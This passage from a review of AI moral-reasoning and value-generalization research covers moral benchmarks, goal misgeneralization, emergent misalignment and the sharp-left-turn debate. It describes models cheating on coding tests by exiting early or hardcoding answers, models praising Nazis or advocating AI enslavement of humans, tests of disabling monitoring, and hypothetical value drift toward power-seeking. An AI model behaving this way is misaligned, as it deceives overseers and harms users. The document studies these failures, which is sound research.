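RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on ETHICS, fell from 90.4% on the ordinary test of everyday morality to 63.4% on the harder one. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples, fell from 73.3% to 66.0%. Much of RoBERTa's lead on the ordinary test therefore probably came from cues specific to the dataset. When trained to rate how pleasant events are, RoBERTa also gave larger prizes lower scores: 15.2 for winning $100,000, 14.9 for $101,000 and only 11.5 for $101,101.

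*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents a smaller test better suited to unfamiliar cases. It has 148 short stories about whether someone may break one of three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers made up the pool rule and varied its purpose, which is to protect children's art from splashes in some stories and an art class from noise in others.

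People largely agreed about many of the exceptions. For example, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of the line, but only 5% would allow it for someone whose flight leaves in three hours. InstructGPT, a leading model at the time, hardly ever allowed an exception. In 98.5% of its errors, it forbade something that people permitted.

Jin and colleagues then had the model answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalize a model for wrongly allowing acts as well as for wrongly forbidding them:

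| Rule | Random guessing | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | 44.9 | 42.4 | 62.1 |
| No interfering with property | 57.6 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| No cannonballing | 48.4 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| All stories | 49.4 | 53.9 | 64.5 |

Always answering "no" would have scored 70.6 on the property stories, so the model's results there are no evidence that it understood the exceptions. The questions helped a lot with the stories about lines but only a little with the pool rule, which the model could not have read about. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, scored 48.5 overall, so training on more judgments was not enough either.

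These models are long out of date, but the design is still good. Changing one feature of a story at a time can show whether a model responds to the purpose of a rule or only to its wording.

### Moral labels and sentiment labels

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on 7,500 examples to identify which moral foundation a text involves, such as fairness or loyalty. When the texts were short moral rules, accuracy approached 100% on the training examples after several passes through the data but stayed well below that on held-out examples. The same model showed no comparable gap when it learned a simpler concept, whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative.

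More training data did not close the gap between the sentiment and moral tasks. The researchers reduced the moral task to two labels, like the sentiment task, and increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000. Accuracy on held-out sentiment examples rose toward 100%, but it did not improve on one moral dataset and improved only slightly on the other.

They attribute this to language models learning meaning from which words appear together, whereas morality depends on what an act means in its context. In their examples, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed are both labeled "authority", but the descriptions have almost nothing else in common. A model could therefore label a new situation correctly only if its training data contained a very similar one. They call this the "pragmatic dilemma".

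To test this, Liu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models to produce moral rules and judgments, and compared each test case with a sample of training cases. In 91% to nearly 100% of test cases, the model gave more probability to the answers of the training cases it represented most similarly to the test case. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar internal states on any subject, so this result is weaker support than it seems.

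Disagreement among annotators could also explain the gap. Suppose that for a typical situation 70% of annotators would choose "authority" and 30% "care", and that the dataset records one annotator's choice. A network can memorize every label in its training set, but no classifier can match more than 70% of new labels on average, however much data it has. Annotators probably agree more often on sentiment labels. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how often a second group of people matches the held-out labels.

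In both cases, the difficulty arose even though the held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for a larger change. On Reddit posts, its standard BERT classifier had an F1 score of 80.8 for detecting any moral content, and a version labeled out-of-distribution had 77.9. For identifying care, the scores were 70.6 and 61.5, and for authority, 59.0 and 49.5. Recognizing that a text is about morality thus seems to carry over better than recognizing which moral concern it involves.

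### Following one moral theory

People's verdicts may be hard to extend to new cases partly because they mix several moral theories. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained models to follow one theory at a time. They used 680 scenarios from an earlier dataset in which people had disagreed about which of two actions was right. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will be able to, and you can kill him or refuse to.

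Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who asks about duties) and a virtue ethicist (who asks about character), and its choices became the answer key. In the soldier's case, the utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two answers were to refuse.

An and Du kept the 171 scenarios in which the theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn rewards. An answer earned 3 points if it matched the chosen theory and lost 1 if it did not. It could earn up to 2 more for reasoning in the theory's vocabulary. The test prompts didn't mention any theory, and these were the scores on the unseen scenarios:

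| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian answers | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological answers | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics never raised the virtue score above its starting value of 0.586. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned so far toward virtue ethics that further training had little effect.

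The scores are not accuracies. The score for a theory f is

exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ)

where s_f is roughly the share of the model's choices that fit the theory, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all three theories. Only the differences between the shares affect the result. If τ is 0.1, for example, a model whose choices fit utilitarianism 80% of the time, virtue ethics 42% and deontology 38% gets a utilitarian score of 0.964. A model with shares of 70%, 32% and 28% gets the same score.

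An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test scenarios during training, which inflates the results. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell. The test scenarios came from the same dataset as the training scenarios and did not differ from them in any particular way, although An and Du call them out of distribution. The experiment still shows that training on 119 examples can shift a model's choices toward a moral theory in cases it was not trained on.

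Fixing the theory does make some moral questions more like calculations. Suppose a utilitarian counts only deaths, and the soldier has a probability p of returning to the war and killing k people. Killing him is then right if

p × k > 1

When p is 0.3, killing him is wrong if he would kill two people (0.3 × 2 = 0.6) and right if he would kill five (0.3 × 5 = 1.5). A learner that had found this rule could apply it to numbers of any size, as with the column method of addition.

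But most of the moral judgment comes before the calculation. Someone has to choose the theory, decide what to count, and estimate p and k, which the scenario does not provide. Someone who chooses utilitarianism must still decide whether to count pleasure or informed preferences, which conflict in the case of the satisfaction drug.

Other theories leave more to judgment. A duty not to kill the wounded can conflict with a duty to protect your comrades, and Ross thought that no general rule settles which matters more. This may be why the deontological model improved less than the utilitarian one, though one small model isn't enough to establish that. Applying a theory correctly also doesn't show that the theory is right, since a model could do so and still reach a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts, such as Alexander's universe full of rats on heroin.

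### The same case in different words

A pendulum's motion doesn't depend on who describes it. A model's moral verdict on a case should likewise stay the same when only the description changes, so researchers can test for this stability without knowing the right verdict.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault in the original posts and in reworded versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance variation, because the models were inconsistent about 8% of the time even when they judged the same text repeatedly. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

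How the models were asked mattered at least as much. When they explained themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts changed. When they received only the story, with no instruction to assign blame, 55% changed. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in 9.2% when they could respond freely. Their free responses often offered support and practical advice.

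Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a person telling her own story may reveal doubts or defensiveness that a third-person version loses. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all of them preserved the central conflict, but a narrator's tone can be evidence too. It would help to know how often people change their verdicts when they read the same rewrites.

Rewording also changed verdicts much more often in unclear cases. It changed 8.9% of the verdicts in which only the other person was originally at fault, and 54.0% of those in which nobody was.

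Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined this pattern in newer models with a better-controlled design. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, using 20 established dilemmas. For each dilemma, only the form of the question changed. For example, a model might be asked in one trial whether it approved of sacrificing one person to save others, and in another whether it opposed doing so. A consistent model would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

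Huang describes the answers with a formula:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s), p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here p₊ is the probability that the model supports the sacrifice when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ is the probability when "no" does. The model's underlying stance θ runs from −1 to 1, and Huang measures it separately, through numerical ratings. The pull of the word "yes" is m, and s measures how gradually the answers change with the stance. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If m is −0.4 and s is 0.2, the results are:

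| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| 0.9 (strongly in favor) | 0.92 | nearly 1 | −0.07 |

The undecided model answers "no" to both questions 88% of the time. The model with a firm stance has the same bias toward "no", but the bias rarely affects its answer. Unfamiliar cases seem likely to leave models undecided. If they do tend to, the wording of a question will matter most in those cases.

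In Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the average difference was −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever option came last. With reasoning, the difference shrank by 0.70. GPT-5.6 Luna was also biased, although its average difference was only −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever label stood for it.

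The models' judgments were steadier than their yes-or-no answers suggest. Their numerical ratings of the same dilemma changed little with the wording or the scale. When the models stated a decision in their own words, two other models agreed 99.3% of the time on what the decision was. These decisions correlated strongly with the ratings (median 0.87). Part of the apparent fragility of moral judgment therefore comes from how it is measured. But the dilemmas were famous and probably appeared in the models' training data, so the study is better evidence about consistency than about how models judge unfamiliar cases.

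### Listing what matters

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that tests have underrated models in another way. MoReBench scores models' essays against criteria written by experts. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the criteria themselves. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89% of the experts' points, while the same models' essays had scored 68–72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general. Correcting this raised the models' essay scores by 18.4 points on average.

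This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations relevant to a case, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86.2% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its essays scored only 53.5%. A long list that mentions harm, consent and fairness will cover much of what any expert writes. Models may also respond to considerations they should ignore. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

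Some changes to a case should change the verdict, so a stable verdict is not always a good sign. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds compromises and other new options to 307 dilemmas, and finds that they alter the judgments of both people and models. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that models give nearly identical kinds of reasoning in six very different dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning varies with the case. A good test would therefore change the morally relevant facts in some versions of a case and only the wording in others, and check that only the factual changes affect the verdict.

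Such a test also goes out of date quickly. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) warns that later models may have trained on its published scenarios, so those models' results on the scenarios should not count as evidence about new cases. Replacing the scenarios is slow because a program can't generate new moral cases with reliable answers the way it can generate new sums.

### The plucked chicken

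In all these tests, the model gets a basically honest description. Armstrong thinks AI systems lack people's ability to notice when a situation doesn't fit its description, and in 2026 he tried a misleading description on Claude Fable 5. He based it on an old anecdote in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken as an example of one.

In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that it would be wrong to exclude him. Claude sided with the objector and treated the fellow as a person. Although it mentioned Plato and Diogenes, it did not consider that the fellow might be the plucked chicken from their story.

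Armstrong argues that a model can reason well about a concept and still reach the wrong verdict because it accepts a bad description. The other tests miss this problem, but one trial is very little evidence of how often it happens. After one failure in one trial, the standard 95% confidence interval for the model's failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

The prompt is also hard to interpret. "Fellow" usually means a person, and Armstrong accepts that the wording was misleading, as the trial intended. Many human readers might make the same mistake. A proper experiment would use many disguised cases and give the same texts to people. It would also include versions in which the small, pale fellow really is a person, because otherwise a model could do well just by treating every description as a disguise.

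### When people's categories shift

Tests of moral judgment usually use human judgments as the standard, but people's categories are not fixed either. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, blue dots gradually became rare. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them about the change or offered them money to be consistent.

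The same thing happened with a moral category. Participants decided whether to approve proposals for scientific studies, which ranged from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. As unethical proposals became rare, they started to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted before.

People widened a physical category and a moral one in much the same way, although an instrument could have corrected only their judgments of the dots. The experiment changed how common familiar cases were without introducing new kinds of case, so it provides a baseline for consistency but not for extrapolation. Huang's models could not have drifted like this, because each trial was a separate conversation, but a model that reviews hundreds of proposals in one conversation might. Training labels could also drift. If models improve and harmful answers become rare, the people who label answers may start to count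 milder ones as harmful. A model trained on the later labels would then learn a wider concept of harm, although nobody had decided to change it.

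## Why do trained values come out wrong in new settings?

A model that judges unfamiliar cases correctly may still act badly in them, because training can give it a different value from the one its trainers intended. In value misgeneralization, a model acts competently in a new setting but on an unintended value. Most researchers call this "goal misgeneralization" because they first studied it in agents that play simple games.

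### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

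"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same points in training, so the agent could score equally well by learning either rule. Which one it learned depended on its inductive bias, and running right was apparently easier to learn. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin far more often.

In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, much as the video generators matched objects by color before shape. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either yellow things or lines, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the trainers wanted the agent to seek lines.

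To tell a wrong goal from clumsiness, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in the new setting:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first probability is that of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights η. The second is the probability of the path if the agent is a "device" d, which follows a policy that does not optimize anything. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first probability is higher on average. For example, a direct run to the far wall is likely for an agent that values going right, and very unlikely for a device that presses buttons at random.

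### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same failure outside reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the value of each letter in an expression such as j + o − 6 and then gives the answer. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned the goal of asking at least one question first.

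In one of their games, an agent learns to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary incompetence. This failure was less harmful, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero.

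A wrong goal also differs from a badly specified reward, where training encourages the wrong behavior from the start. The drug that makes customers report satisfaction can illustrate all three failures:

| Failure | What training rewarded | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Informed choice | Orders the drug because it mistakes it for a vitamin |
| Badly specified reward | Satisfaction ratings | Gives the drug, as its training encouraged |
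| Value misgeneralization | Informed choice, but only in cases where customers were also satisfied | Gives the drug, because it learned to value satisfaction |

Someone who sees only the assistant's behavior cannot distinguish the second failure from the third. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can happen in the same system.

A better understanding of the world tends to cure incompetence, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that it can make a wrong goal more harmful, since the system then plans more competently toward it. An assistant that confused drugs with vitamins would stop doing so if it knew more about drugs, but one that valued satisfaction would get better at choosing which drug to give.

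*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent lacked the concept, and a value involving the coin could not have governed its behavior, even though it seems to recognize the coin and ignore it. Language models are a better test of whether a concept governs behavior, because they can already describe harm and honesty before anyone trains them on a narrow task.

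### From insecure code to bad advice

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version in *Nature*, describes the original experiment and several new ones.

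Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for weaker models.

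Three control experiments help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misbehavior. The third group trained on the same insecure code, but in their training data the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models did not become misaligned in the same way either, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters as well as the content of its answers.

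Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 models from the third control, which had trained on the educational requests, did give misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from those requests. A harmless reason for the bad code therefore seems to limit where the misalignment appears, without removing it.

The same effect appears with other training data and in other models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Every dataset caused significant misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on four model families, including the newer Qwen3.5,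 and alignment fell in all of them.

Even harmless training data can make a model misaligned. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and music. Its average misalignment score across four tests rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the tests check whether a model would disable monitoring of its work or frame a human colleague to gain more power.

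Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the bad behavior in emergent misalignment is diffuse and serves no particular goal. The causes also differ, since the CoinRun agent was trained with a correct reward and these models were trained on bad examples. Both still concern how far a value learned in one setting extends to others.

### Cheating on programming tasks

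Developers train assistants on programming tasks that a computer scores automatically. A model can sometimes get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on training tasks like the company's own became broadly misaligned, according to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Dubiński and colleagues add that this misalignment persisted in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

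This result is more worrying than the insecure-code experiment because it required only training tasks with loopholes that a model could find, and nobody had to write malicious examples.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the effect in a smaller setup with 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. A model can pass by making its program exit before any test runs, or by copying the expected answers into the code. The researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. If cheating leads to broader misalignment only because the model regards cheating as wrong, these documents should have prevented the misalignment, but they did not. Perhaps they changed what the model could say about cheating without changing how it represented cheating.

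### Where the misbehavior appears

Many researchers have explained emergent misalignment as a change of character, in which the model starts to play a villain. Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in GPT-4o. Training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activations that then became active on unrelated questions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalization from the training data. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured each prompt's distance from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse order. For the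 original models, it averaged −0.07.

These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports the main point, since it also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores afterwards.

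A simple linear learner shows why distance would matter. Suppose the learner scores a harmful answer as a linear probe would, with a weighted sum of the prompt's activations. A training step that favors the harmful answer adds a multiple of the prompt's activations to the weights. For any other prompt, the harmful score then rises in proportion to the sum of the matching activations multiplied together. If the training prompt has an activation of 2 for code and 1 for seeking help, the results are:

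| New prompt | Code | Seeking help | Rise in harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another coding request | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 |
| A question about life, with the answer in code format | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |
| The same question in plain words | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A remark that asks for nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experiments on language models show a similar pattern, even though the models are not linear. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to put its answers in a code template, the rate was 22.3%.

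Content can act as a cue too. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes for other dishes. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Li and colleagues also tested whether all these models share one "misalignment direction" in their activations. The directions were similar in a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical model and one trained on insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. This is strong evidence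 against a single misalignment direction common to all such models.

Their evidence against the persona explanation is weaker. They compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been instructed to be evil, and found that distance from the training data did not consistently predict harm in the instructed models. But the results varied greatly between models. In Olmo, the correlation between distance and harm was almost the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). A model could also play a villain more readily in some contexts than in others, so finding more harm in some contexts does not rule out a persona.

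Tagade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages the assistant's usual character without replacing it with a coherent new one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most also lost the ability to recognize their own writing. Training a model on random answers about which text it had written made its misalignment worse, which suggests that the damaged self-image is part of the cause. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, since it described itself normally after training on insecure code.

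Some findings about emergent misalignment may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first reports that a handful of good examples could repair a misaligned model almost at once, then shows that a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the effect. When the lengths were equal, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Li and colleagues similarly found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half.

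### Values that shift together

Emergent misalignment is itself a case of broad generalization. A model that had learned only a pattern in code would not be expected to praise Nazis, so a model that does must represent insecure code and cruel opinions as having something in common. The linear learner above assumes this by using one score for every kind of harmful answer. The experiments are therefore evidence that language models have broad evaluative concepts that apply well beyond the training cases, although the models then act on those concepts in the wrong direction.

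It is less clear that the bad examples share a moral quality. Wrong answers in mathematics and a preference for out-of-tune recorders are not immoral. A better description might be "answers that people wouldn't want from an assistant", which covers insecure code, bad taste and cruelty.

If values are linked in this way, training on a good value should also change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models on 49 of the values, one at a time. One method trained a model to prefer the response that better fitted the value in each of 4,000 pairs, and the other trained it on examples that followed the value. They then measured all 66 values in more than 11,000 scenarios where two values recommend different actions.

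Suppose a is the original model's score for honesty, from 0 to 1, and a′ is its score after training on another value, such as kindness. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if honesty rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if honesty falls

If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.7, G is 0.25, because the model has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect honesty. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.45, G is −0.25. Every scenario sets two values against each other, so a fall may only mean that the model gives honesty less priority when it conflicts with another value, not that the model has stopped valuing honesty.

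Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. For each value, they found a direction in a model's activations by comparing responses that support the value with responses that oppose it, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations. They expected that if two values had similar directions, training on one would raise the other. The rank correlation between this similarity and G was 0.45. The similarity of the values' written descriptions gave a correlation of only 0.05, so a developer can hardly tell from a list of values which ones will change together.

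A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. No method based on similarity could have reached 1, because kindness is as similar to honesty as honesty is to kindness, whereas training on kindness may affect honesty more than the reverse. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.89. Activations therefore help predict how values will generalize, but much of the effect of training remains unpredictable.

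The links between values were similar in different models. The full patterns of similarity among the 66 values had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, although all of these models had learned from human writing. The links also seem to matter when a model's values are challenged. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on six values each and then inserted messages that violated those values into their conversations. Models whose six values had more similar activations tended to recover better (correlation 0.43).

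### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks trained values will fail just when AI systems become most capable. In 2022 he argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalize further than alignment. In his view, many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately. But a system can think accurately whatever goals it pursues, and nothing pushes it as strongly toward its developers' values.

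Failed predictions can't expose a wrong value the way they can expose a false belief, such as the belief in phlogiston. An assistant that valued satisfaction would give a customer the drug, see that the customer was delighted, and count that as a success.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread people's genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire. When people became intelligent enough to understand this, they still didn't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Soares expects AI systems to take a similar "sharp left turn", in which they become competent far outside their training but lose the good behavior they learned in it.

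He also said in advance that correct answers to moral dilemmas would not reassure him. This is reasonable, because such answers show that a system has moral concepts, and his claim is about what the system pursues. But setting those answers aside makes his claim hard to test. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because he expects little further evidence before then.

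Some critics reject the analogy with evolution because, they argue, evolution did not give people their values directly. It produced circuits that make food and company rewarding, and each person learned values from those rewards. On this view, people's values should be compared with what the circuits reward, and these match much better. Soares himself grants that developers can foresee problems and adjust training, which natural selection could not do.

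The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He thinks judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Small children, for example, know what they want long before they can get it. The reward models that developers use to score a language model's answers are often a small addition to a large network, which suggests that scoring answers is easier than producing them. Millidge also thinks a system can handle uncertainty about values by treating doubtful outcomes as bad, but such caution doesn't make up for a missing capability, such as knowing how to build a bridge.

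Tests of moral judgment support his claim that judging is relatively easy for language models. But he and Soares are partly answering different questions. The ability to judge outcomes is evidence that a system has moral concepts, while Soares doubts that those concepts will govern its behavior.

Trinh and Nguyen's experiment is also a small test of the argument from caution. They let the CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved its results, but when the method for deciding when to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. A system can be cautious about an unfamiliar case only if it detects that the case is unfamiliar. Language models represent far more than this agent did, so they might do better.

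The other experiments partly support each side. In CoinRun, the agent's skill carried over but its goal did not, as Soares would predict, though training on a few more varied levels largely corrected the goal. Capabilities do not generalize automatically either, because a learner corrects a false belief only if the belief leads to a failure it can detect. The network that predicted planetary orbits never learned the force behind them, since its errors about force did not affect its score.

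Emergent misalignment fits the idea of a free parameter quite well. A model's values seem to be linked so that they change together, but the links do not determine the direction of the change, and 6,000 examples were enough to shift GPT-4o's values in the wrong direction. Bad training data caused that shift, however, and these experiments did not test Soares's prediction that growing capability will cause one even after good training.

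The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. People who keep watching and correcting a system give it feedback about values that the world does not provide, and a system that learns and acts largely on its own goes without that feedback. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic. One reader objected that capabilities will probably grow smoothly, which would let developers learn from each generation of models before they build the next. The reply was that this amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

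### When a simpler value takes over

Richard Ngo describes another way values could go wrong, even without bad training data. In *Value systematization*, he suggests that an agent may come to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Scientists do this with beliefs, as when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest moral example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary intuitions about kindness and fairness and replaces them with a single concern for welfare.

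A new scientific theory has to fit the data, while a new value only has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving the values the agent already has. An agent that cares a lot about simplicity may give up many of its old values where they conflict with the new one, as utilitarians do when they accept conclusions that most people find repugnant.

An AI system might start out valuing emotional connection with its users and appearing trustworthy. Ngo suggests that it could systematize these values into "gaining influence over humans". The new value would lead to much the same behavior in ordinary conversations, but quite different behavior if the system had a chance to seize power. Systematization can also help. A system that values obedience and human morality might come to value what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. This value is close to the informed-choice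 rule and would rule out the satisfaction drug.

Ngo sums up his idea as "grokking values". When the clock network grokked addition, it ended up with a simpler method that was also correct. But the simplest summary of a set of values may not be one that the people who hold them would endorse.

The evidence from emergent misalignment is mixed. Li and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment on a single task. A preference for simplicity would explain this, since "give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers only about code". But the model trained on poisoned fish recipes behaved badly around boats and fishing and normally elsewhere, so it did not learn the simpler rule.

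That result is closer to the opposite process, which Ngo calls value concretization. A value becomes narrower when the training data reward only a narrow version of it. For example, a system that wanted resources in general might come to want only money if money were the only resource in its training. In the fish experiment, most of the recipes were harmless, so the data rewarded a narrow rule.

None of these experiments shows a model replacing several good values with one simpler value. Researchers fine-tuned the models on one kind of behavior at a time, but Ngo expects this systematization when a system has to weigh many values against each other, perhaps only after it meets a new kind of situation. He also expects AI systems to be more conservative about their values than people are, because large networks have less need to save space by simplifying.

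## Can training make values carry over to new settings?

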